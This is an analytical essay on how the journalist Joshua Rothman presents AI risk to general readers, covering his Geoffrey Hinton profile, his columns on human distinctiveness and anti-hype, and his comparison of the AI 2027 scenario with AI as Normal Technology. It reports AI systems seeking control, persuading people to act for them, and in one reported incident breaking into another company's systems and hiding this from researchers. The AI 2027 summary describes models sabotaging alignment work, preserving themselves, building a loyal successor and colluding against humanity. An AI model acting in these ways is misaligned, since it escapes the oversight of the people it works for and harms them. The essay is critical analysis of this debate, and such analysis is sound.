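# How Joshua Rothman presents the risks of artificial intelligence to general readers, 2023 to 2026

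## 2023: The profile of Geoffrey Hinton

Joshua Rothman is an American journalist who writes about science, philosophy and technology for general readers at *The New Yorker*. He had meant to become a professor of English. According to Poole's (2025) interview, *Joshua Rothman*, his doctoral dissertation was about problems in the philosophy of mind and how they appear in novels. He finished it around the financial crisis of 2008, when there were no academic jobs, so he went to write for the Ideas section of *The Boston Globe*. He joined *The New Yorker* in 2012, and Carnegie Council's *Joshua D. Rothman*, an early biographical note, lists him as its archive editor. By 2023 he was ideas editor, and GoldLab Foundation's *Joshua Rothman* records that he has since become a staff writer with a weekly column on intellectual life, Open Questions. He told Poole that he wants to leave no reader behind,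 and that this can make his style a little cheesy.

Rothman uses a few terms repeatedly in his writing on A.I. A neural network is a computing system, loosely modelled on the brain, that learns by adjusting the strengths, called weights, of the connections between simple units. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Rothman later defined alignment as the suite of techniques meant to make A.I. act in accordance with human commands and values. Superintelligence means A.I. that exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks. An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently take away its control over its future.

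Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, had spent decades on neural networks when few colleagues thought them worth the trouble. In 2023 he left Google and began to warn the public about what the field had made. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) tells his story. The article, dated 13 November, was written for a special issue of The New Yorker on A.I. and covers the largest danger the issue discusses. The letter introducing the issue, by the magazine's editorial director, Henry Finder, lists reports on smaller and more immediate problems, such as police misuse of facial recognition, and an essay by Daniel Immerwahr arguing that worries about digital disinformation are misplaced.

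### The visit and the science

The article, about 10,000 words long, recounts the four nights Rothman spent at Hinton's cottage on a two-acre island in Georgian Bay, Ontario. He tells the history of neural networks between scenes of walks, meals and the felling of a tree. The opening pages alternate paragraphs on how neurons change when a person learns with paragraphs on the path to the shore. Scanlan, who published the whole text with Rothman's comments on the website Nieman Storyboard, asked him why he began inside the brain. Rothman answered that A.I. began there too, and that he wanted readers to consider early on "the possibility that the mind is a kind of machine." Readers therefore picture the likeness between brains and networks, on which Hinton's whole case depends, before they meet anyone who doubts it.

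Rothman explains the technical material better than most popular accounts do. The hardest part is backpropagation, the method by which most neural networks learn. A network gives an answer, and the training procedure measures how wrong it is. The procedure then works backward through the layers, adjusting each connection in proportion to its share of the error. Over many rounds, the answers improve. Rothman compares this to a Kafkaesque court. A judge tells a jury that its verdict was wrong, the jurors find the three who swayed them, those three trace the people who misinformed them, and so on, until everyone listens a little less to bad influences. He told Scanlan that he had first tried a Presidential election and a corporate bureaucracy, and kept the court because it showed that humans ultimately tell the machine what is right.

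Rothman also explains that researchers could not program a network in the ordinary way, edit its weights directly, or easily tell what the weights meant. He compares them to Hinton with his chainsaw, because they could make cuts here and there but then had to let the process unfold. Rothman does not emphasize how this bears on the danger, but the page is the most useful in the article for a reader who wonders why people would find it hard to control a machine they built.

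Scanlan suggested that the warning of a takeover was the news peg, the current event that justifies running a story. Rothman agreed that it was a peg, but said that the piece centres on whether artificial intelligence is a real kind of intelligence, and that the arrival of the large language model prompted it more than the warning did. He wanted to write something that anyone could read, and "hoped to write a humanist piece."

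### From autocomplete to control

In his kitchen, Hinton argues that training a system to be really good at predicting the next word forces it to understand what the speaker is saying, because there is no other way to predict that well. He is responding to the common dismissal of language models as glorified autocomplete.

The profile's evidence is ChatGPT's explanation of a joke. Hinton had written to someone at Fox News that "Fox News is an oxy moron," and he asked ChatGPT to explain the line. It answered that the line meant Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron," it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. The joke is a good test because it was new and depends on sound, spelling and politics at once, but ChatGPT explained the second half only after a hint, and this is a single exchange. Rothman then describes Hinton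 fetching a dead dragonfly from a cupboard and explaining that the larva, an underwater monster, dissolved into soup, from which the dragonfly was built. The larva stands for the human writing that goes into a model, and the dragonfly for what comes out. The comparison makes the claim easy to grasp but isn't evidence that it is true.

Later research supports about half of Hinton's argument. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews studies of how these systems work internally and concludes that surprisingly sophisticated mechanisms can emerge from next-word training. It also argues that the training task tells us little about how a model accomplishes it. This undermines both the dismissal of these systems as autocomplete and Hinton's "only way" claim, because naming the task does not describe the mechanism. The disagreement is also partly about the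 word "understanding", which, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, has no agreed rigorous definition. On some accounts, it depends entirely on whether a model has satisfactory internal representations of the world.

Hinton next claims that such systems may surpass us, and he bases this on a difference in hardware. In his last years at Google he worked on chips that would learn as brains do, with knowledge fixed in their physical connections. They would run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt, but each chip would have to be trained separately, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Today's networks store their weights as numbers that anyone can copy, so ten thousand networks can learn ten thousand different things and then share them all. In the accompanying radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he adds that people cannot do this because their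 brains are wired differently, so one brain's connection strengths would be useless to another. This is the strongest part of his case, since weights can in fact be copied, and it shows that digital systems can pool knowledge very fast. To conclude that they could become superintelligent, Hinton would also need to show that pooled knowledge brings superior ability at nearly everything, and he does not argue for this.

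The profile then turns to control. Hinton says an effective system must be able to set its own subgoals, and that one subgoal, to "get more control," helps with almost any goal. The research question, he says, is how to keep a system from ever wanting control, and nobody knows the answer. The radio version explains this more fully. Anyone who wants to fly back to the United States must first get to an airport, which becomes a subgoal even though nobody assigned it. Hinton argues that an A.I. would soon notice that it could do most things better if humans stopped interfering. Cutting it off from levers and buttons would not help, he says, because it could talk people into using them.

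The step to control therefore has its own short argument, which depends very little on the argument about understanding. Hinton says on the radio that a chess computer has no ego that thinks about winning and is simply wired to try to win. If that is enough for having a goal, a system might seek control without understanding anything, and understanding a great deal would not necessarily make it do so. Either answer to the question that Rothman calls the centre of his piece could therefore leave open how dangerous A.I. is. Understanding makes a system more capable, which increases the harm it could do, but it may also lower one of the risks. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an example Hinton gave in September 2026 of an A.I. told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really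 smart one would realise that the people who asked had not meant that. Hinton still worried that the smarter system would take control anyway, as a way to get things done.

Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that the same means, including power, are useful for very different final goals. The claim is less secure than the profile makes it sound. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences, both informal arguments and mathematical theorems, and finds that none establishes the claim in the strong form that the case for catastrophe needs. Control could be useful to a system without the system pursuing it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much, because one often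 cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks the prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is very close to Hinton's scenario. This exception also supplies a link that the profile lacks, because the reason to fear AI seeking control is that it might surpass us, not that it might understand.

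### The doubters

Rothman attributes the first objection to unnamed skeptics. They point out, he writes, that people learn by having experiences, while neural networks process huge stores of information about a world they don't really inhabit. When Scanlan asked where this came from, Rothman said it was general knowledge: "I extrapolated it from my training data, as it were." Hinton's rebuttal begins in the sentence after the objection and leads to the dragonfly.

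Rothman names one doubter, Yann LeCun, a former collaborator of Hinton's who ran A.I. at Meta at the time. LeCun says that any teenager can learn to drive in twenty hours and any cat can jump its way to the top of a shelf, but that A.I. systems in 2023 came nowhere close, except for self-driving cars that needed hundreds of engineers and a map of the whole city. He is not scared of A.I., because he expects it to be relatively easy to design systems whose objectives align with ours, and because he thinks the wish to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with both men, recounts some of the history and defends words like "thinking", but Rothman does not report his view of the danger.

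Hinton dominates the article, which describes his island and his life and quotes mostly him. Rothman told Scanlan that he spoke to perhaps a dozen other people on background and quoted only a few, to avoid "talking-head syndrome." Yet on whether machines will seek control, Hinton and LeCun get almost equal space, with a little under sixty words of direct quotation each, excluding Hinton's aside about Trump and the Capitol. Hinton's line about getting more control also appears in the caption to the opening illustration, while LeCun's answer comes near the end.

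Rothman then answers LeCun himself. He recalls the spiders at the cottage, which covered the windows with webs and expanded their territory with no wish to dominate. Ant colonies also want nothing, yet they kill competitors in vast numbers. Rothman introduces the webs pages earlier, in a quiet moment after Hinton has described his second wife's death. He told Scanlan that he tried them in several places because they had become a metaphor for how A.I. might grow to cover the world. The comparison answers the remark about testosterone by showing that expansion doesn't require a lust for power. But spiders and ants are products of natural selection, which rewards whatever spreads, and the dispute is about whether training does anything similar to a neural network. Rothman also doesn't answer LeCun's stronger point, that engineers can design the objectives. He concludes, "Either Hinton or LeCun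 could be right."

The dispute continued after the article was published. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI (A.I. models with software that lets them carry out tasks in many steps) broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. LeCun, who has since left Meta, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what their makers had asked, inside leaky and badly designed enclosures. Hinton, in Ma's report, stressed that the agents had worked together and hidden what they did from the researchers. LeCun's description may well be accurate, but it does not count against Hinton's view that systems adopt subgoals while doing what they were told.

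Rothman then returns to Hinton and asks why we don't just unplug A.I. Hinton replies that it is not unreasonable to say we'd be better off without it, but that people won't give it up because nations compete and the technology is too useful. Asked what we should do, he says, "I don't know."

At the end of the article, Rothman looks back at the cottage's big room as he leaves and wonders whether an A.I., which might imagine such a place, would ever need one. In the boat he considers the myths that people apply to the technology. It may be a Copernican story, in which humans lose their special place, or a Promethean one about stolen fire. He mentions the view that we are fooling ourselves, with help from companies that hope to profit, and then settles on Eden and the forbidden apple. At the marina Hinton comes out of the greenery with a live garter snake for his partner, Rosemary Gartner, and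 then asks whether they shall brave the crossing. Rothman told Scanlan that he included the myths partly to make the snake's meaning obvious and a little tongue-in-cheek. The ending is charming, and it softens the subject. In an Eden story everyone is implicated and curiosity is to blame ("who would choose not to know how knowing works?"), so Rothman gives only one sentence, among the myths, to the firms that build the systems and the doubters who think those firms are selling something.

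### What the portrait adds

Rothman does not think a profile has to settle such disputes. He told Poole that it is more a matter of showing the type of person for whom a set of ideas would be natural, and that the implicit question is not whether the person is right. This view of profiles is defensible, but it is awkward when the subject says that machines may take over, because readers will want to know whether he is right and have largely his character to judge by.

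Rothman gives readers many reasons to trust Hinton. He writes that Hinton is no egotist because his life has been "too grief-shadowed for that," a phrase that came from Rothman's editor. In its notes to the podcast version, The New Yorker suggests that Hinton may be franker than the heads of A.I. companies because he has no remaining financial stake. On the air, David Remnick, the magazine's editor, brought up the tens of millions of dollars that Hinton had made by selling a company to Google. The narration can also make Hinton's opinions read like fact. Rothman told Scanlan that some passages use free indirect style, in which the narrator speaks from inside a character's head. He was explaining the sentence "Learning, not knowledge, was the engine of intelligence," which is Hinton's opinion. Elsewhere Rothman writes that a trained network "knows, and makes use of its knowledge," and so answers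 in passing the question he has called the centre of the piece.

All this very probably makes the danger more believable than the bare argument would, though the evidence is indirect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that readers rated the same text as less persuasive when it was labelled as the work of an A.I. expert than when it was labelled as the work of a human one. It concludes that beliefs about a source can affect how people judge a message, independently of its merits. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studied the audience at a Harvard book talk followed by a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced A.I. developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent afterwards, and estimates changed most among those who knew least about the subject. Rothman writes for such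 newcomers. But the audience encountered the speaker and the argument together, so their effects can't be separated, and neither source tested a magazine profile.

Hinton has earned some of the added credibility, because few people know the technology as well as he does and he is warning against his own life's work. His bereavements, which he brings into the argument himself, don't add to it in the same way. His second wife, Rosalind, turned down chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in favor of homeopathy. His third, Jackie, studied the statistics with him and stretched a prognosis of one or two years to three. He tells Rothman that this is quite relevant to A.I., which one can meet with denial or stoicism. By denial he means wanting to stop the technology, which he likens to the first impulse to cut out a cancer. The comparison assumes that A.I. is like a disease we already have. His grief makes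 it more persuasive to say that nobody can stop A.I., but that is a political forecast, which facts about mortality don't support. Remnick said on the radio that the attitude sounded a little fatalistic, and Rothman replied that Hinton would call it stoic.

Hinton's position has shifted since the profile. In 2023 he declined to sign a petition for a six-month pause in research, arguing that China would not stop. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain A.I. This is not a complete reversal, since he had allowed in the profile that a United Nations that really worked might manage something similar, but he no longer sounds resigned. Three weeks later, according to Booth (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, he warned that humanity might turn out to have been better off without A.I.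 He had called nearly the same thought not unreasonable on the island.

Rothman reveals little of his own opinion in print. He finds it "striking" to hear such an alarming view from such a prominent researcher, and he says that we don't know what A.I. will become. He spoke more freely on the radio, where he told Remnick that Hinton's outlook "freaked me out personally." He also found it at least consistent, unlike that of people who say nobody can stop the technology and then sign letters proposing to stop it for six months. He recalled that the world did build a system for regulating nuclear weapons, but that it took a while and bad things had to happen first.

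Remnick then asked whether the benefits outweigh the existential threat. Rothman answered that he had thought of A.I. as just statistics before he wrote the piece, but now found it incredible. His earlier view was close to the anti-hype he would later warn against. People are really smart, he said, and "if we can build it, we can hopefully control it in some way." Hinton had spent four days telling him that being able to build it doesn't mean we can control it, and Rothman's own felled tree, which comes down by itself once the cuts are made, illustrates why. He still concluded, "I think it's worth it."

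## August 2024 to April 2025: Human distinctiveness and the case for taking A.I. seriously

Rothman's profile of Hinton mostly reported Hinton's fear, but in his column, Open Questions, Rothman argues for himself. *In the Age of A.I., What Makes People Unique?* (Rothman, 2024), dated 6 August, opens in a barbershop. His barber had used A.I. to write a birthday poem for his girlfriend, because he couldn't rhyme well, and she cried when she read it. She then showed it to a really smart friend. The barber expected the friend to see through it, but the friend didn't. Everyone in the shop laughed, "a little darkly."

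Rothman adds the poem to a list of things that only people could once do, along with code, jokes and parts of scientific work. He had asked Hinton whether we could control A.I., and here he asks what will be lost when it does the work of teachers, doctors and writers. Theologians and philosophers used to define human beings by how they surpassed animals. Rothman writes that it is harder to compare ourselves with machines, because no person can write as fluidly and quickly as an A.I., yet no person would advise anyone to eat a small rock every day, as Google's A.I. had recently done.

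### What people would lose

He looks for an answer in two books. In *A.I. Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that the term "A.I." covers technologies of very different quality. They imagine a world whose only word for transport is "vehicle," where people argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. They are most wary of predictive A.I., which tries to forecast outcomes such as how well a job candidate will perform. Researchers who tested Retorio, a predictive system that scores video interviews, found that candidates could change their scores drastically by wearing glasses or sitting in front of bookshelves.

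Another system, an early experiment, predicted which pneumonia patients needed to stay in hospital overnight. It was more likely to recommend sending people home if they had asthma, because patients with asthma recovered faster in its data. They recovered faster because hospitals often admitted them directly to intensive care, so following the recommendation would have denied them the treatment that helped them recover. Nobody ever used the system. Rothman concludes that a capable decision-maker asks where an intuition came from and whether acting on it might make it false. He counts this awareness of our own fallibility among human strengths.

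The second book is *The A.I. Mirror*, by Shannon Vallor, an Edinburgh University philosopher who has also worked on A.I. ethics for Google. Vallor compares today's A.I. systems to a bathroom mirror, which produces a reflection and not a second body. She thinks they reflect thoughts and feelings without having any. People develop virtues such as courage and honesty slowly, by choosing them again and again, and a chatbot has no life in which to do so. She calls it bullshit when a chatbot tells someone that it has missed them all day, because the chatbot has no notion of emotional truth to betray. She fears that people who grow used to such imitations will forget what love and creativity are, and thinks they have already begun to.

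The threat in this essay is to people's sense of their own worth, not to their survival. Rothman mentions computers rising up to dominate humanity only to say that this isn't Vallor's worry, and he cites Hinton only for the view that A.I.s might already have emotions or points of view. The two dangers are largely independent, because a system could pursue control, as Hinton's chess computer pursues a win, even if Vallor is right that there is nothing behind the mirror.

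Rothman qualifies the skeptics' case by pointing out that companies are spending billions of dollars on more powerful A.I., and that somebody may yet build systems with goals and moral commitments. He still concludes that whenever an A.I. replaces a person we should presume that we lose something, "perhaps a great deal," and that we should see its abilities as powerful but never really humanlike. The presumption is reasonable. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to replace the teacher, and the asthma case shows how a system can find a real pattern and still miss what the doctors contributed. "Never" is harder to defend, since he has just granted that more complex artificial minds may be possible, and in the profile he wanted readers to consider that the mind might itself be a kind of machine.

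His evidence is also uneven. We can learn little from a hiring tool's failures about the very different kind of system that wrote the barber's poem. Rothman notes that the first is predictive and the second generative, but he still draws a conclusion about A.I. in general, the habit that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against in their story about vehicles.

### Anti-hype and the light bulb

By the following spring, Rothman had turned to people who were not thinking about A.I. enough. *The New Yorker* published his essay *Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?* (2025) by 2 April, when the website RealClearBooks listed it. The essay opens with his in-laws' beach bungalow, in an old condo development among big hotels and towers. Replacing the bungalows with something larger has always seemed inevitable, but nobody has done it, probably because eighty per cent of the owners would have to agree to sell.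 Rothman writes that eighty per cent of people hardly ever agree about anything.

Rothman again introduces a large subject through a homely, slightly comic story, and this one suits the question in the title. People easily stop thinking about a change that has seemed inevitable for decades but hasn't happened. A bylaw and the owners' habit of disagreeing have kept the bungalows standing, but they could still be sold.

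Similar columns appeared around the same time as the essay. Camille Bromley, introducing a *Q&A* interview in the Columbia Journalism Review (2025), groups Rothman with Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* and the technology writer Casey Newton. Klein's sources in government and the A.I. companies expected artificial general intelligence, or A.G.I., generally defined as a system that can match or exceed people at any cognitive task, within two or three years. Rothman in particular, according to Bromley's summary, asked people outside the tech industry to join the discussion about it.

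Rothman thinks they are kept out partly by "anti-hype," his word for the reflexive dismissal of A.I. by people who have heard too many sales pitches for it. The word doesn't fit Narayanan, Kapoor and Vallor. They are deeply skeptical, as Rothman had written in August, but they have examined what they criticise and give detailed reasons.

His historical example of anti-hype is an eminent engineer who protested in 1879 against the praise for Thomas Edison's light bulb. The description fits Henry Morton, a chemist and the first president of the Stevens Institute of Technology. According to Today in Science History's *Henry Morton Quotes*, Morton said that everyone acquainted with the subject would recognise the lamp as "a conspicuous failure." *The New York Times* printed his reasons on 28 December. He argued that all earlier attempts at such a lamp had failed and this one had nothing new, that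 dividing electric light into many small lamps wasted a great deal of energy, and that supplying them on a large scale would take immense currents. Three days later, hundreds of people took trains to Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, and saw dozens of the lamps burning.

Morton's objections rested on a serious problem, however. Rival systems relied on large currents, which needed thick and very expensive copper conductors. Morton missed that Edison's team had already worked out a new way to avoid those currents. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a lamp can draw the same power from a tenth of the current if the voltage is ten times as high and the lamp's resistance is a hundred times as great. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* describes how the team decided around the end of 1878 to look for a high-resistance lamp, and in October 1879 found one in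 a few inches of carbonised cotton thread, sealed in a glass bulb with an exceptionally good vacuum.

He would have looked much wiser a year earlier. On 16 September 1878, the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel* reported Edison's announcement that he had discovered how to make electricity a cheap and practical substitute for gas. Edison promised to have all the problems under control within weeks, and gas shares fell steeply. But his lamp at the time used platinum, and it flickered, melted or broke. He worked with platinum for more than a year before giving it up. Mary Ann Hellrigel, a historian at the engineers' society IEEE, calls his announcement "woefully premature" in IEEE-USA InSight.

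This fuller history supports Rothman's account of where anti-hype comes from. By the time Edison had a lamp that worked, he had already claimed success once, and people were tired of hearing about it. The British magazine The Engineer was also scornful, running the headline "Mr Edison's latest electric light." Its present-day editors write in *January 1880* that they can almost hear the weariness in "latest." Hype can therefore lead informed people to dismiss a real advance when it arrives.

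The history doesn't show that such doubters are usually wrong. Edison's doubters are famous because the light bulb succeeded, while hardly anyone remembers those who doubted inventions that failed. The blogger David Gerard, writing about theories of how technologies catch on, calls this survivor bias. The Economist's *Free exchange* tries to count the failures using data from Gartner, a firm that has charted excitement about new technologies for decades. It estimates that six in ten technologies that fall into disillusionment after early excitement never recover, so someone who wrote them all off would be right more often than not. The figure is only a rough guide to A.I., because it concerns adoption, not what experts had predicted.

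Max Read, a journalist and critic of the tech industry, raised a version of this objection when Bromley interviewed him for CJR. He wanted somebody who believes in A.I. to explain why it will transform the world when cryptocurrency, which its promoters described in similar terms, did not. The light bulb story doesn't answer his question, since a promoter of cryptocurrency could have told it too. A better answer is that A.I. was already doing useful work. In *The AI Backlash Backlash*, a newsletter from shortly before Rothman's essay, Read grants that A.I. output had become much more reliable since 2022 and that more people had found productive uses for it. He objects chiefly to talk of A.G.I., which he thinks has no agreed definition and helps companies raise money. Someone can hold that view without claiming that A.I. doesn't work, as Morton claimed of Edison's lamp.

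The comparison also leaves out danger. Morton said that the lamp would fail, not that it would hurt anyone, so his mistake is no reason to fear A.I. Promoters can use the comparison with electricity to argue against fear. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks arguing against A.I. is as pointless as arguing against electricity, according to his biographer Stephen Witt, who appeared on the same episode of The New Yorker Radio Hour as Rothman that April.

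Rothman could answer the objection by dropping the claim that skeptics tend to be wrong. If there is a fair chance that A.I. will change a great deal, and being unprepared would do serious harm, people should prepare even if skeptics have been right more often. The light bulb example adds very little to this argument, which depends on the evidence about A.I. itself. Rothman came close to making this argument on the radio.

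### The conversation with Remnick

The interview, in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, took place the week the essay came out. David Remnick introduced Rothman as more optimistic than Hinton and later asked why he had such equanimity. "Well, I don't really," Rothman said. "I'm pretty freaked out about it." He was talking about A.I. itself, though in 2023 he had used the same words about Hinton's outlook. He added that there is no single answer to how the future will go.

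Asked for Hinton's main concerns, Rothman named somewhat different dangers. He began with war, saying that we should expect the country with the best A.I. to have the best robot army, and that the American government was already researching automated fighter planes. He then described automated government, in which an A.I. might decide the length of a prison sentence or whether somebody qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. He said that people will have less say in how things go and computers will have more. Hinton fears that a system will take control because control is useful to it, whereas in Rothman's examples people hand over control one decision at a time. Readers can find these examples worrying without deciding what a machine wants.

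Rothman described two scenarios for when the technology might arrive. In one, "we live in a science fiction novel," and it arrives in the next year or two through what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which A.I. systems design better A.I. systems, which design better ones in turn. Rothman said that this scenario was real and was the one Hinton worried about. He thought a functional government would step in, but said "we don't have one really." In the other scenario, the technology takes a while, and people have time to agree on limits. He suggested a law against computers that pretend to be adults and prey on children.

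Because Rothman takes both scenarios seriously, his case for paying attention to A.I. doesn't depend on the promoters being right about dates. This partly answers the objection about failed inventions. If Edison's case predicts anything, it favours the slower scenario. His first central power station in New York opened in 1882, four years after he announced that he had solved the problem, and IEEE-USA InSight counts only 169 Edison stations across the country by 1888. But the comparison can't rule out the faster scenario, because a lamp could not design a better lamp, whereas an A.I. system might design a better A.I. system.

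Rothman wants teachers, parents and people like himself, "a humanist who works in media," to say what A.I. should and should not do. For example, he said that many people who work in A.I. think schools could just go away, and that this is a narrow way to think about what schools do and how children live. The August essay's presumption that we lose something when a machine replaces a person here becomes a practical reason to speak up before anyone replaces teachers.

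Rothman told Remnick that "right now there isn't enough discussion of AI," and that people had not yet tried to make themselves heard. Read disagrees, at least about the press. He told Bromley that he didn't think journalists had been underestimating A.I., and that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest newspapers were plainly not skeptics. Both could be right, because columnists can write often about a subject that people rarely raise in public settings such as school-board meetings.

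Remnick suggested instead that people feel helpless before such complex technology and have no political power over it. Rothman said "Absolutely," but denied that we are totally powerless, and mentioned that his school district was discussing a ban on cell phones. He was dismayed that this had taken until 2025 but encouraged that it was happening. He compared the phone to a hot stove and A.I. to a furnace, and said that having touched the stove, perhaps we won't walk into the furnace.

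If Remnick is right, criticising anti-hype won't do much good, because people who feel powerless have less need for proof that A.I. matters than for evidence that speaking up works. The phone ban is some evidence that it does, but the ban came many years after the phones. A delay like that might be tolerable if A.I. develops slowly. In the faster scenario, Rothman conceded, "we really don't have much of an opportunity to intervene," and his only proposal for it was a functional government, which he thought the country lacked.

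## May 2025: Two opposed forecasts compared

In April 2025 Rothman described a fast future and a slow one to Remnick, and that month researchers published a long account of each. He compares the two accounts in *Two Paths for A.I.* (Rothman, 2025), which RealClearBooks listed on 28 May. The essay opens with Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who quit OpenAI in protest in 2024 because he thought the company wasn't prepared for the future of its technology. Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, a research group in California. Rothman spoke to him by phone and found him "affable, informed, and anxious." He contrasts Kokotajlo with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists whose book he had used the previous August. Rothman interviewed all three, and writes that it was like discussing spirituality with Richard Dawkins and the Pope.

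### How *AI 2027* reaches catastrophe

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain builds its models chiefly to speed up A.I. research. In early 2026 they make its progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster, so it achieves in a week what would otherwise take a week and a half. By March 2027 a model called Agent-3 writes code better than any human, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it. Progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without A.I., because writing code is just one part of research. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better than any person at all parts of the research, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress every week. This is recursive self-improvement, which Rothman had described on the radio and now puts at the centre of his summary.

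OpenBrain's staff soon lose the ability to check what they have made. They need several days to verify one day of Agent-3's work, so they use the older Agent-2 to help. Agent-4 reasons in long strings of numbers that even Agent-3 can't follow. Training has mostly rewarded success at tasks, and honesty only where somebody could check it. Agent-4 therefore comes to care about its research and its influence, and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. Its copies try to preserve themselves as a group because survival helps with everything else they want, much as in Hinton's argument about control.

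OpenBrain catches it. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment work, as though it had been sabotaging that work. The safety team wants to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. But China, which has stolen an earlier model, is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to itself. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people could plausibly have kept control. An arms race follows, then a treaty that the American and Chinese systems arrange for their own benefit. In mid-2030, biological weapons kill nearly everyone.

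Rothman summarises *AI 2027* as a scenario in which superintelligent A.I. dominates or exterminates humanity by 2030. That matches the ending written first. *AI 2027* also has a "slowdown" ending, which starts from the same committee meeting and in which people stay in control, so his summary makes the story sound more inevitable than it is. He also places China's central A.I. zone in Taiwan and treats it as a response to self-improving A.I. In *AI 2027*, China creates the zone a year earlier, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant on the mainland. A Chinese data centre in Taiwan would mean that China had already taken the island, but in the scenario its officials are still debating whether to do so.

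### Why inventions spread slowly

The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) two weeks after the scenario came out. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the paper, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that a new method changes society only after somebody has turned it into a product, people have learned to use it, and organisations have restructured around it. Edison's first central power station opened nearly forty years before electricity showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Learning from experience can also be slow. A program can become superhuman at chess within hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar process, because their mistakes could kill people.

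Rothman illustrates this with Moderna's Covid vaccine, which the company designed in under a week and took about a year to roll out. An A.I. that designed the same vaccine in a minute would have saved less than a week.

The vaccine shows why cures might take a long time to reach patients, but it gives little evidence of how quickly danger could arise in a laboratory, so it doesn't count against the scenario. In *AI 2027*, new drugs still move at an "excruciatingly slow" pace through the American drug regulator in 2028, but by then people have already lost control. The self-improvement happens inside one company, and nobody outside it has to approve a model before that model starts designing the next. Kapoor and Narayanan later drew a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), writing that an attacker can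 do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything.

Their case for safety therefore depends more on the difference between capability and power. A system's power is its ability to change its surroundings, and a very capable system may have little power. People who fear superintelligence generally assume that capable systems will gain power, so they try to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from gaining power. They borrow methods from industrial safety and computer security, such as fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, circuit breakers that halt it, regular audits, and a rule that no system gets more access than its task requires. They call deception by A.I. "a mere engineering problem," though an important one, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other A.I. to detect deception.

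Rothman cites keeping humans in the loop as an example of the sensible and rather bland advice in "AI as Normal Technology." But "AI as Normal Technology" gives this only a "very limited" role if it means that a person approves every decision, because the person will start to approve things without looking, or a less careful competitor will win. Rothman could also have made more of two other points. The paper's timescale of decades applies to A.I.'s effects on society, and the paper expects it to hold even if research sped up enormously. It could therefore be right about the economy while Kokotajlo is right about the laboratories. The paper also explicitly leaves out military A.I., although an arms race between governments drives much of Kokotajlo's scenario.

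### Form and world view

Rothman argues that these forecasts have a literary problem, because the shape of a story influences what goes into it. A cautious forecaster may play down unlikely possibilities, while an imaginative one may dwell on what is interesting at the expense of what is likely. He values scenarios for making readers imagine things they would rather treat as hypothetical.

One of the scenario's authors, Eli Lifland, describes the same trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out the details is valuable even if any one version is improbable. The authors did not want to simply assert that a superior intelligence would find some way to win. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, volunteered to rewrite the text in a more engaging style, and the authors joke that "the fun parts of the story are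 his." Every added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told.

Rothman's point applies equally to the drier paper, because someone can list safeguards without describing a situation in which people need them. Officials in the scenario also agree to have an emergency shutdown system, but writing the scenario required thinking about why nobody would use it. The explanation given, that the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and a rival is close behind, is believable.

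But forecasters' beliefs also shape the form they choose. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that the scenario's authors keep asking them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They decline because they think human choices could still lead to radically different futures.

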